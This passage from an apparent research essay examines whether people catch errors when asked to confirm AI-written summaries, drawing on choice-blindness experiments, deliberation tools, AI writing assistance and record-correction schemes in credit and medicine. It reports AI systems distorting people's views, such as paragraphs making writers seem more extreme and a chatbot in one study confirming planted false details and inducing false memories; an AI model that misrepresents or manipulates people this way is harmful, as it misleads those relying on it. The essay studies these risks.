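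Kevin Cochran and other psychologists named this effect *memory blindness* in a 2016 paper, which added an experiment with a police line-up. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment. Participants watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. Some then saw a different face presented as their choice, and over half of them didn't notice. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the switch chose a different person than before, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Some of that difference could be due to memory, because people who remember a face well are more likely both to notice the switch and to choose the same face again.

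Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, tested the effect face to face. Their 54 participants watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, three of which the experimenters altered using hidden stickers. Participants accepted 39% of the altered answers. In a second questionnaire, they changed 68% of these in the direction of the alteration, but changed only 19% of their answers to unaltered questions. The second questionnaire followed immediately, so some people may just have wanted to be consistent with what they had said in the discussion.

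People who correct an error may still be influenced by it. When participants in this experiment rejected an altered answer and marked the scale again, 64% of the new marks were closer to the false version than the original mark had been, and 19% were further away. But imprecise marking could also have contributed to this pattern. The alterations averaged 56 mm on a 96 mm scale, so there was usually more room for a new mark to land on the false side of the original mark than on the other side.

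Suppose the AI's summary gives 23 November as the date the tenant emailed her landlord, but her form has 13 November. She reads the summary, doesn't notice the error and confirms it. A week later, the adjudicator phones to ask when she reported the fault, and she says 23 November. Because her answer matches the summary, the adjudicator cuts her reduction from 21 days to 11. But her answer came from the summary, so it isn't a second source for the date. She could have been an independent check on the date before she read the summary.

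The correction step can therefore do harm even when nobody asks for a change, and the accuracy condition does not account for that harm. As a precaution, the clerk could ask the party for the key dates and facts before showing her the summary, then compare her answers with both texts. No experiment has tested this with case summaries.

The effect also occurs when people report their own symptoms, not just things they saw once on a screen. Cochran describes an experiment by Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011), in which people rated how often they had each of 90 psychological symptoms. The experimenters raised two of the ratings by two points on a five-point scale and then asked participants about them. About 63% of participants accepted both changes, and a week later these people reported more of those symptoms than of others. If a summary overstated a benefit claimant's symptoms, the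 claimant might sincerely repeat the overstatement to the next doctor.

A real case shows how confident a person can become in an earlier statement. Sheryl Hilde survived a shooting at a campsite in 2003 that killed her husband. Police asked her leading questions in hospital, and she identified Samuel Lawson. She later had no memory of that interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to remember Lawson as the gunman, and at trial she testified that she "always knew it was him". A jury convicted him, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. Cochran and colleagues interpret this as choice blindness, but acknowledge that nobody can know exactly what happened in a single case. The leading questions may have caused much of the distortion in her memory before she saw any record.

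Using a chatbot to take parties through their summaries could add to the problem by giving them false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed people about a robbery and asked misleading questions, such as one implying that the robbers had come by car. When people accepted the false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated on it. They formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and a week later 36.8% of their responses still reflected the misinformation. The experimenters planted these errors deliberately, but a chatbot working from a faulty summary could ask similar questions by accident.

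### Showing the source record beside the summary

If people miss errors because they are relying only on memory, an obvious remedy is to show them the source record. An experiment with body-worn cameras suggests that this works but has drawbacks.

Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, had 97 students play police officers and watch a theft in a bar through a virtual reality headset. A simulated camera on each student's chest recorded the scene but missed some of what the student saw, because its field of view was narrower than the headset's and students often turned their heads away from where their chests were pointing. A week later, half of the students wrote a statement. Half of those who had written one and half of those who hadn't then watched their own footage, while the others watched a nature film. Afterward, students who had already written a statement could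 amend it, and the rest wrote their first.

Watching the footage made people's final statements more complete and more accurate. Those who had watched it gave about 45 correct details and one wrong one, compared with 29 correct and three wrong among those who hadn't. But details the camera hadn't recorded made up only 4% of their correct details, compared with 8% for the others.

The 24 people who wrote a statement, watched the footage and then amended their statement added an average of 10.5 true details, deleted or fixed 2.3 false ones and deleted 2.3 true ones. These averages imply that they removed about 90% of the errors in their first statements and about 7% of the true details. The true details they deleted were mainly things they had seen but the camera had not recorded. Adams and colleagues call this *camera conformity*. They had expected writing a statement first to protect such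 memories, but it didn't. The number of true details deleted varied widely, so a few people may account for much of the loss.

Whether this is a problem for a correction step depends on what the party is checking. If the tenant is checking whether the summary matches her form, the form contains everything relevant. She can compare the two and see that 13 November has become 23 November. The risk arises when she is also thinking about what really happened. Suppose she phoned the landlord on 10 November, before she emailed him, and had planned to mention the call. If she finds no trace of it in the form or the summary, she may begin to doubt that she made it or decide that it isn't worth raising. An asylum applicant might likewise give up on a remark that the interpreter failed to translate, because the transcript doesn't contain it.

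A scheme could reduce this risk by asking the party separately whether the summary matches the record and whether the record leaves out anything true. It could also keep every version of what the party wrote. The participants with cameras deleted true details from the final statement, but anyone who had kept the first statement would still have those details.

### Conditions that raise detection

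The experiments support some ways of helping people notice errors much better than others.

| Condition | Detection rates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text instead of hearing it | 72% against 15% | One direct comparison |
| A short delay | 55% after a day against 27.5% after two weeks; 76% within half an hour against 47% after a month | Two sets of experiments, with the same pattern |
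| A warning that the text may contain errors | 9% before the warning, 31% after it | The same people before and after, with no unwarned group |
| A question about the particular detail | No comparison | Inferred |
| The source record beside the summary | No comparison | Inferred |
| Marks on doubtful passages | No comparison | Inferred |

The first pair of figures for delay comes from an experiment by van Bergen and colleagues (2010), described by Sagana and colleagues. Participants also accepted details that the experimenters had added to their statements, and those who distrusted their own memories accepted more of the false information.

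It is unclear how much the warning itself helped in the alibi experiment, because participants also had a second chance to think about each passage after it, which might have helped on its own. Christianson and colleagues told everyone to search for mistakes, and those who listened to the text still found only 15% of them, so an instruction doesn't make up for presenting the text badly.

In both the alibi experiment and the experiments with typed statements, the interviewer asked about every altered detail. Most correction steps would instead give the party a page of text and a box to tick. Targeted questions probably help people notice errors, so people given a tick box would probably notice a smaller share of them than the participants did. A form that asks "When did you first tell your landlord?" would be closer to the experimental conditions. It should leave the answer blank, because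 a date filled in from the summary could prompt the tenant to repeat an error.

Putting the source record beside the summary should help because the party can compare the two instead of relying on memory. The body-worn video experiment supports this indirectly. Footage helped people fix nearly all their errors, but those errors were in their own accounts, not in someone else's version of them. Marking doubtful passages should save the party from searching the whole text, but it could backfire if she assumes that someone has already checked the unmarked passages.

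Detection rates vary so much that a correction step could either improve or reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, accepting bad requests spoils about 14 sound summaries. If nothing else changed, a detection rate of 15% would fix about 7 faulty summaries, and a rate of 72% would fix about 35. The fixes would outnumber the spoiled summaries only if the detection rate were above about 28%.

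### Altered statements and AI summaries

An altered statement is the person's own text with a few details changed, while an AI summary is entirely new text. This could make errors harder for the tenant to spot, because she can't notice that a sentence sounds unlike her when she wrote none of them. But she knows that a machine wrote the summary, whereas participants in the experiments believed they were looking at their own words and had no particular reason to be suspicious.

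But knowing that someone else wrote the text may not protect her memory. Cochran told half the participants that the altered answers came from another person. Their memories shifted towards the false answers at least as much as those of participants who thought the answers were their own.

The errors in these experiments also differ from those in AI summaries, where omissions are common. Of the 270 alterations to the alibis, 217 replaced one detail with another, 43 added something and only 10 left something out. Sagana and colleagues used only replacements. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence of how often people notice omissions. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, so people may notice a smaller share of the errors in AI summaries than they did in these experiments.

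When AI summaries alter facts, they may do so in ways that people are bad at noticing. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), most errors were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, and one of the main types was a wrong date or sequence of events. Participants in the alibi experiment noticed only one of 20 alterations to times, durations or the order of events. That is a small sample, but rent disputes, benefit claims and asylum cases often depend on such details.

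Summaries of conversations can also attribute a remark to the wrong person. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that lets people in a meeting correct such mistakes aloud. Its simulations used a language model in place of the people making corrections, so they can't measure how often a person would notice a mistake. Wu's experiment used people and AI-written text, but the text wasn't about them. A direct test would be to record interviews, have a current model summarise them, add known errors of each kind and ask the interviewees to check the summaries.

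A tenant with hundreds of pounds at issue has more reason to read closely than a student earning course credit, and so may notice more errors. In an experiment that Cochran and colleagues review, people reported their own past misdeeds, and the experimenters changed some answers to make the participants look worse, for example from "never" to "sometimes" having shoplifted. Participants missed only about 15% of these changes in the same session and 36% after a week. People seem fairly alert to false accusations against themselves. An error in a summary may not look like an accusation, though, especially to a tenant who has never heard of the 14-day rule.

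Real parties may also be tired, frightened or reading in a second language, while Sagana and colleagues tested students in their native language. Every participant whose statement the experimenters altered had at least one error to find, whereas only about one summary in eleven contained an error in the Home Office pilot. At that rate, most parties who read carefully will find nothing wrong, and people who check summaries often, such as lawyers and caseworkers, may gradually stop looking for errors.

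## Studies in which people corrected an account of their views

The tenant can check 13 November against her form, but a summary of what somebody thinks, values or knows is harder to check because that person may be the only authority on it. Researchers in several fields have shown people such a summary and let them change it, which is closer to a correction step than secretly altering their statements. Few of these researchers asked anyone else whether the changes made the summary more accurate.

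### Revising a statement of what a group thinks

Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* is an AI system that drafts statements a group can agree on. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

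1. Every member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings.
3. Members rank the leading drafts, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system drafts new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms, and members rank those.
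5. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last or because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms and then ranked statements, some of which came from a version of the system that had not received the criticisms. The statements that used the criticisms ranked higher.

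So the revision round gave people a statement they liked better, and it did so because of what they had written. This doesn't show that the statement also became a more accurate account of the group's opinions. The endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a member can agree with a bland statement that omits her main point. A panel of 155 outside raters compared the AI's statements with ones by human mediators and found the AI's clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. But the panel did not compare drafts from before and after criticism.

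The closest thing to an outside check on the revisions is a text analysis by Tessler and colleagues. They used software to place each opinion and each statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then calculated how much weight the statement gave to the minority side. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues think the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it, and the revision then moves towards the critics.

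If an accurate account of a group gives each view space in proportion to its support, the revision round made the statements slightly less accurate but better liked. Proportion may be the wrong standard, since a minority with a serious objection arguably deserves more than its share of the text. The measure also captures only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could score well while garbling everyone's reasons. But the mechanism would be worrying in a rent dispute, because a joint summary that moves towards whoever complains about it would favour a landlord who complained more than the tenant did.

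Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that designers can change the voting rule inside the system, for example to amplify minorities, which at least makes the weighting an open choice. A more basic objection is that the system aims at agreement at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus. I expect this objection to matter more for case summaries than for politics, because the easiest way to write a summary that both tenant and landlord will endorse is to leave out the date they disagree about.

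### Minorities in summaries nobody corrected

The Habermas Machine used a small specialised model and handled a few opinions at a time, while public consultations have thousands. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on Americans' opinions about ten public questions. The study had no correction step, so its results show what such a step would have to repair.

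To score so many summaries, the researchers collected 4,500 sets of human ratings, trained a small model on 3,600 of them and kept the other 900 to test it. Each rater wrote an opinion on the question and then judged, among other things, how well a summary represented it. The trained model's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is still noisy but better than the roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. None of the raters had contributed opinions to the summaries they judged.

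For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the question on tariffs and by about 0.02 for the one on how AI changes life. For comparison, the best and worst models scored less than 0.1 apart. Summaries also represented opinions less well when software identified them as unusual from their wording, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

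Few people both felt outnumbered and made rare arguments. Those who felt outnumbered often held common views and expressed them with doubt, like the respondent who wasn't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. People with rare arguments, such as one who thought tariffs helped restart conversations about race, usually didn't realise how unusual their arguments were. A correction step depends on people objecting when a summary leaves them out. Those with rare arguments may not expect to be left out, and those who write hesitantly may be the least likely to insist on a correction.

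### Approving an account of oneself

An account of one person's views doesn't require weighing people against each other. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a GPT-4 chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in a similar choice. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind the slogan, or asked for a story from the person's life. It then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. The person could edit the card until satisfied.

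97% of participants reached a finished card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose opening message was ideological felt as well represented as the others. These are good results for perceived fairness, or something close to it, but they don't measure summary accuracy, because the participants themselves supplied the ratings. An outsider with the transcript would also have had trouble scoring the cards. The chatbot was meant to move people past statements like "abortion is murder" to something more personal, so a card that matched the opening message would have been a failure.

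In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three 2025 AI models then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Finally, 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

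Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. But even after the edits, and excluding paragraphs the writer liked less than their own, the AI's version made writers seem more extreme to readers by 4.5 points out of 100, more confident by 7.8, and less angry by 3.7. Readers of the AI's version were also much more likely to think the writer was well educated and a native English speaker.

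The distortion was largest when the model had only a rating to work from, averaging 10.5 points across the 20 qualities that readers scored out of 100. It was still 4.8 points when the model was told to rewrite the writer's whole paragraph, which is the closest condition to a case summary because the model had the complete source record. The writers who sounded least sure of themselves changed the most. Those at the tenth percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those at the ninetieth. A tenant who writes "I think he was abroad" would be in the first group, and she might well approve a version without her doubt because it reads better.

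Some of these people said they had expressed themselves badly the first time, so the AI's paragraph may have been the more accurate one. But writers also told Röttger and colleagues that they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, rating this 35 out of 100 for acceptability, and then approved paragraphs that did. In a second study, 669 writers did the same task. Those who first saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme were not reliably more likely to edit than those who saw no notice.

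A third study came close to testing accuracy against satisfaction directly. Röttger and colleagues had the model write several paragraphs and used software to choose the one likely to be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also cut the share of writers who preferred the AI's version from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the more accurate paragraphs made the writers sound less clear and knowledgeable. An agency that tuned its summariser on how often parties clicked "confirm" could therefore make its summaries less faithful even as parties became more satisfied with them.

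Nothing depended on these opinions, and the errors were in tone. But tone can affect a decision. In a game with real money, readers entrusted more to people whose paragraphs an AI had written, and the increase was largest where the AI had distorted most.

People may intervene more when the text is about their own lives. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a system in which two people look back on a conflict between them and each edit an AI's inferences about their own side. Participants accepted 64.8% of 142 inferences, modified 29.6% and rejected 5.6%. They made changes more often than the political writers did, even though each decision covered a single inference rather than a whole paragraph. However, relatively few people made these decisions, and no independent judge assessed whether the edited versions were more accurate.

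What people change may matter as much as how often they make changes. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that they edited the suggestions to keep their own voice and improve the phrasing but often left the framing alone. If the tenant's summary presented her claim as a complaint about the landlord's rudeness, she might fix the adjectives but not move the delay up from the second paragraph.

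### Learners who dispute a computer's estimate

Tutoring software offers a better test of accuracy, because there is evidence of what a student knows. Such software keeps a *learner model*, an estimate of the student's knowledge based on their answers. Since the 1990s, some designers have opened this estimate to students. Students can change an editable model as they like, but to change a persuadable one they have to show that the estimate is wrong by answering further questions.

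For a 2010 master's thesis, *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, Britland planted errors in an editable learner model. Twenty engineering students at the University of Birmingham answered multiple-choice questions on six topics in the C programming language. For each topic, the software then displayed a sentence beginning "You believe", with a five-point scale that the student could adjust. It misreported two topics for each student, and nobody told the students about these errors. The software reported a misconception on one topic where the student had shown knowledge, and knowledge on another where the student had shown a misconception.

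Fifteen of the 20 people corrected the unflattering error at least partly, eight of them by the full length of the scale, and none corrected the flattering error. Under the accuracy condition, the repair rate was therefore 75% for errors that hurt the party and zero for errors that helped.

The students also changed many ratings that Britland had not tampered with. According to the thesis's tables, 17 students altered 51 ratings. Of these changes, 15 repaired Britland's tampering, and 33 of the other 36 moved the student towards the textbook answer. Fifteen students ended up looking stronger than their answers had shown.

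The students had nothing to gain by leaving flattering errors in place, and there is a more innocent explanation than self-interest. A student who read "You believe" followed by a false statement about C may have recognised that it was false and said so, while one who read a true statement may have found it convincing, whatever they had answered ten minutes earlier. The screen also had a button beside each topic that opened a short explanation, so a student could learn the right answer and then edit the model to match. The edited model would then reflect what the student now believed, but not the answers on file.

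Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested a system in which the student had to argue. They gave 25 children aged 10 and 11 a set of science questions on six topics. The software kept two scores between 0 and 1 for each topic, one for the child's stated confidence and one for its own estimate of the child's knowledge. After each answer it updated the estimate by the rule

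*new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × result*,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets how much the latest answer counts. With *α* at an illustrative 0.3, two right answers in a row raise a score of 0.20 to 0.44 and then to about 0.61.

Half the children could only look at the two scores and revise their own. The rest could also discuss the scores with a chatbot, which pointed out disagreements, explained its evidence and offered more questions. Across all the children, the gap between the two scores, added up over the six topics, fell from 1.74 to 0.82. It fell by 1.35 on average for children with the chatbot and by 0.45 for the others.

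Kerly and Bull treat the smaller gap as a sign that the children had become better at assessing themselves. That holds if the software's estimate was right, but if it was wrong, a child who gave in to the chatbot also closed the gap, and the results don't show which happened. A teacher-marked test at the end would have helped to distinguish the two cases. The design is worth copying in one respect, which is that a child could change the software's estimate only by answering more questions, not by insisting, so every change to it came with evidence. In *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models*, Bull suggests this sort of negotiation as a way to keep learner models accurate now that software draws on more data about each student.

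### Interviewees who check the researcher's account

For decades, sociologists and health researchers have sent interviewees their transcripts or a summary of the findings, a practice called *member checking*. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba strongly recommended it in their 1985 textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry* as a way to make qualitative research credible, and many guidelines still recommend it.

In *Feedback from Research Participants* (2017), David Thomas found little evidence that routine member checks, in which participants review a study's data or findings, improve research findings. He thought they had other uses, such as getting permission to quote someone readers might recognise. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) studied the effects of having interviewees in a Canadian health study review their own transcripts. The review added little to the accuracy of the transcripts and could introduce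 bias, because some people removed material that the researchers considered valuable.

A transcript is harder to improve than a summary, since a competent typist has already got most of it right. But any correction step can also make a record less complete, as when an interviewee deletes a candid remark about her employer, though she may have an excellent reason. Many of the people researchers write to never reply, and their silence could mean that the account is right, that they never opened it, or that they disliked it and didn't want a quarrel.

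In a newer version of the practice, people edit their own answers to an interview chatbot before submitting them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) measured how much personal information the edits removed, which didn't depend on the participants' opinion. When an AI suggested what to change, 95% of the manual edits reduced the personal information. When people edited freely, 19% of the edits reduced it, 12% increased it and 69% left it unchanged. The free-editing percentages could come from as few as 26 edits, and people may have been trying to improve their answers in other ways. Even so, the contrast suggests that an open invitation to check a text mostly doesn't produce the particular change the designer wanted. Neither kind of editing significantly changed the quality of the answers.

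### Corrected errors and changed minds

Reading an account of one's views can change them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without an AI statement, and their groups came no closer to agreement. Reading the drafted statement, or criticising it, changed people's views in a way that reading the raw opinions did not.

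But people can prefer the new text without having changed their view. In 66.6% of rounds, people said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original opinion did. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. If both figures cover the same rounds, then in at least 26.9% of them people reported no change of view but still thought the group statement expressed it better. An edit or an approval can therefore mean that the account misrepresented the person's view, that the person had expressed it badly, or that the person has since changed their mind.

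One participant in *ASIDE* shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from a change of mind. She revised nine inferences about her own words, explaining, "I was really saying the opposite of what I meant." Where the AI had inferred a grievance, she wrote a plea for reassurance. Perhaps she had meant that all along, or perhaps she came to see the quarrel differently while reading about it. An outsider with a full recording couldn't tell which. Klingefjord and colleagues' participants likewise said they finished with a better idea of what mattered to them than they had at the start. This suggests the interview was useful, but it also means the card records a view that the interview helped to form.

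Decision-makers need to distinguish an AI error from a change of view because the remedies differ. Suppose the tenant's form says that the cold flat was "a nuisance", and the summary repeats it. When she reads the summary later, she decides that it was much worse than that. Her new view may be more considered, and she may also have learned that hardship affects the award. The clerk should leave the summary of the form unchanged and attach her new statement with its date, so that the adjudicator can read both and ask her about the difference. If the clerk replaced "nuisance", the tenant's change of view would look like a correction of an AI error.

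Recording people's own words first makes a later change of mind easier to see and may also protect their memory. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, when they helped 18 people turn their ideas about fair credit scoring into measurable criteria. Participants explained what fairness meant to them before the researchers introduced standard measures, with a reminder that these were examples and not meant to alter the original ideas. Participants reviewed and confirmed the criteria the researchers helped them write, and anyone who doubts the result can compare it with the participants' original explanations.

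An experiment on AI summaries could go further by asking people for their view before they see the summary and again after they edit it, and by having an outsider compare each edit with the interview transcript. If a person's two answers match and the transcript supports the edit, she has corrected a misreading. If her answers differ and the transcript supports the original wording, she has probably changed her mind. If her answers match but the transcript doesn't support the edit, she may have expressed her view badly in the interview or may be improving her case, and the researchers would have to ask her which.

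## Evidence from older correction schemes: credit files, medical notes and interview records

Researchers give participants in an experiment the text to check, but outside the laboratory people have to learn that a record exists, get hold of it, and decide that a correction is worth the trouble. Borrowers, patients, witnesses and asylum applicants have been able to correct their records for years, in some cases decades. Officials, doctors and ordinary databases produced nearly all of these records, so the error rates don't carry over to AI summaries, but people's habits in using or ignoring a right to correct probably do.

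### Credit files

A credit file lists a person's debts and how reliably they have paid them, and lenders use it to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, told the Senate that anyone who turns a person down for credit or a job because of the file has to tell them so, and the person can then get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate. A person who waits for this notice sees the file only after being turned down.

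Congress asked the FTC to study how accurate credit files were. The FTC's main study, reported in 2012, had 1,001 volunteers. *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, a note by the law firm Hunton, explains that each volunteer reviewed reports from the three big credit agencies with a study associate, who encouraged them to dispute any error that might matter. According to the FTC, the company behind the FICO score then rescored the files, and the researchers compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

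26% of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their credit score. The FTC reported that one in five volunteers had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute. Roughly three-quarters of the people who found an error therefore got at least one change. For 5% of all volunteers, the errors could have meant worse terms for a loan or insurance.

Few borrowers have a helper, and most don't check their file in a given year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, estimated in 2012 that about 44 million people a year obtained a copy of their file, fewer than one in five of the people who had a file. It also estimated that people contacted the agencies with disputes about 8 million times in 2011. Complaints to the Bureau about credit reporting have since risen sharply, to more than two million in 2024. This doesn't mean that the files have become worse,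 because a complaint is only an allegation, one person can send several, and some people dispute debts they know they owe.

The "one in five" figure counts only errors that the volunteer noticed and the agency agreed were errors, so it is not an error rate either. In 2015 the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had failed, and only 37 now accepted that the information was right, according to CBS News' *Some credit report errors never get fixed*. The other 84 may have been right or wrong. The FTC acknowledged that the disputed items were only potentially inaccurate, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) notes. The one-in-five count probably also omits errors in the borrower's favour, such as a missed payment that the file leaves out.

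The follow-up also checked for *reinsertion*, in which negative information reappears after an agency has removed it. Something similar could happen to a case summary if someone asks the AI to regenerate it after the tenant has restored her date.

### Medical notes

Since 2010, a growing number of US hospitals have let patients read their doctors' notes online. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three health systems. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had at some time found a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those, 42.3% considered the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

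One of the very serious mistakes was in the summary of a pathology report, which listed two lymph nodes with cancer when the full report described three. The difference changed the stage of the disease and the treatment options. The doctor had read only the summary. The patient read both and told the doctor, and the treatment plan changed. Another patient, a pianist, had seen a doctor about pain in her hand and later found that the note recorded no pain.

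Bell and colleagues did not check these reports against the records, and some may reflect disagreements with the doctor. Only 21.7% of the people they invited answered, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond.

Many patients never open their notes. The paper *The 21st Century Cures Act* reports that patients at one US hospital viewed 99 of the 708 inpatient notes shared with them in March 2021, or 14%. In April, when a federal rule on sharing notes took effect under the law of the same name, they viewed 1,126 of 18,304, or 6%. Automatic sharing increased the number of notes patients read about elevenfold, even though they read a smaller share of them.

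In a national Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it. Among respondents who had used mental health care, half had found an error and 35% had found an omission. Omissions may be rarer than errors, or harder to notice.

The share of patients who request changes to their records varies enormously with how the hospital invites requests. Bell and her team ran a one-year pilot with 41 doctors in which patients could report problems through an online tool (Medical Xpress, 2016). Physician's Weekly covers a similar project with obstetrics and gynaecology patients. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* (Nguyen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a national US survey of people with online records. *Patient-initiated electronic health record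 amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) reviews seven years of formal requests at the University of Michigan's hospitals, where patients had to request their chart in writing, sometimes for a fee, and then ask for another form. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, staff invited patients to comment on their list of medicines before an appointment, according to the health-records magazine For The Record.

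| Scheme | Share who reported a problem or asked for a change | Share of those requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a reporting tool | 8% of patients who read their notes sent feedback | 64% of safety concerns upheld as definite or possible |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 3% of patients who read a note | – |
| National survey of online record users | 6.5% in a year | – |
| Michigan, formal request | 0.2% of requests for a chart led to one | 50% |
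| Geisinger, medicines list | 89% of returned forms | 67% after a phone call with a pharmacist |

The Geisinger figure excludes patients who didn't return the form, and medication lists go out of date, so many of the changes were probably updates rather than corrections. Still, the contrast with Michigan is large. Geisinger's patients had a short list, a form that asked about it, and an upcoming appointment where their answers would matter. A correction step for case summaries could include all three.

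Out of every 1,000 patients in the pilot, about 440 read a note, 37 sent feedback, eight raised a possible safety concern, and clinicians upheld about five of those concerns. OpenNotes, which promotes note-sharing, reports that 99% of patients and their carers found the tool valuable. This figure measures value rather than fairness, but the pilot is another case in which far more people valued the chance to correct a record than changed one.

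A rough estimate of how many errors such a scheme could repair can assume that 44% of people read the record, as in the pilot, that 58% of those who notice an error act on it, as in Sweden, and that half of the requests succeed, as in Michigan. Even if readers noticed every error, the scheme would repair only about 13% of them, or fewer than 12 of the 90 faulty summaries in the earlier example of 1,000. The estimate combines figures from three very different populations, and a party waiting for a decision has more reason to read the record than a patient whose appointment is over.

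### What happens to a request

At a Michigan hospital, the clinician responsible for a disputed document decided whether to change it. Of 818 separate requests from 181 patients, 78% were to correct errors. Clinicians approved half of the requests to correct errors and 59% of the requests to add missing information.

Some approved requests corrected obvious errors, such as a patient's history that listed "fibrocystic breast cancer" instead of fibrocystic breast disease, which is benign. Other disputes were about judgement. A doctor who had described a patient's social life as "absolutely chaotic" refused to delete the phrase but was happy for the patient's own opinion to go on file under her name.

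Patients asked the hospital 54 times to remove information that Hanauer and colleagues classed as valid, and clinicians agreed to 15 of these requests (28%). When the valid information concerned drug-seeking behaviour, clinicians refused 13 of 14 requests. The 28% rate is about the closest measure these schemes offer of how often an institution accepts a self-serving correction, although patients can have good privacy reasons for wanting a true statement removed.

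The approval rate for the other requests doesn't measure accuracy, because the person who wrote the disputed note usually decided the request. A refusal may have kept an accurate note intact or left an error in place. Some of the patients Bell and colleagues surveyed had tried for months to get a correction, or had never received an answer.

Clinicians approved 35 of the 36 requests from patients who had looked at an online page or a printed visit summary, a much higher rate than for other requests. These showed things like current medicines, allergies and diagnoses, but not the doctor's full notes. Patients may be more reliable about short factual entries than about narrative, or doctors may be more willing to change a list than their own prose.

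From 2015 to 2021, patients in Sweden could attach comments of up to 500 characters to their medical notes, but nobody had decided what the comments were for. In 20 of the country's 21 regions, only the patient could see them. In the other, Uppsala, patients could share comments with staff, but staff had no legal duty to read them. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) analysed 1,655 shared comments from 659 people in Uppsala, a region of about 400,000 people. Users had to switch the function on again at every login, which helps to explain the low number.

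About 36% of the comments pointed to something the patient thought inaccurate, such as a note about the wrong foot. Most had nothing to do with the note's content. Patients reported new symptoms, complained about rude doctors and asked for prescriptions, and a few mentioned suicidal thoughts. A tenant given an open comment box might also use it to raise unrelated problems. An office that invites comments therefore needs somebody to read them soon enough to act on an emergency.

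### Police statements that witnesses signed

In England and Wales, a police officer usually interviews a witness, writes up the account as a statement in the witness's name, and asks the witness to sign it. This is very close to a case summary with a confirmation box. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared recordings of 15 such interviews, mostly about thefts, with the statements written from them.

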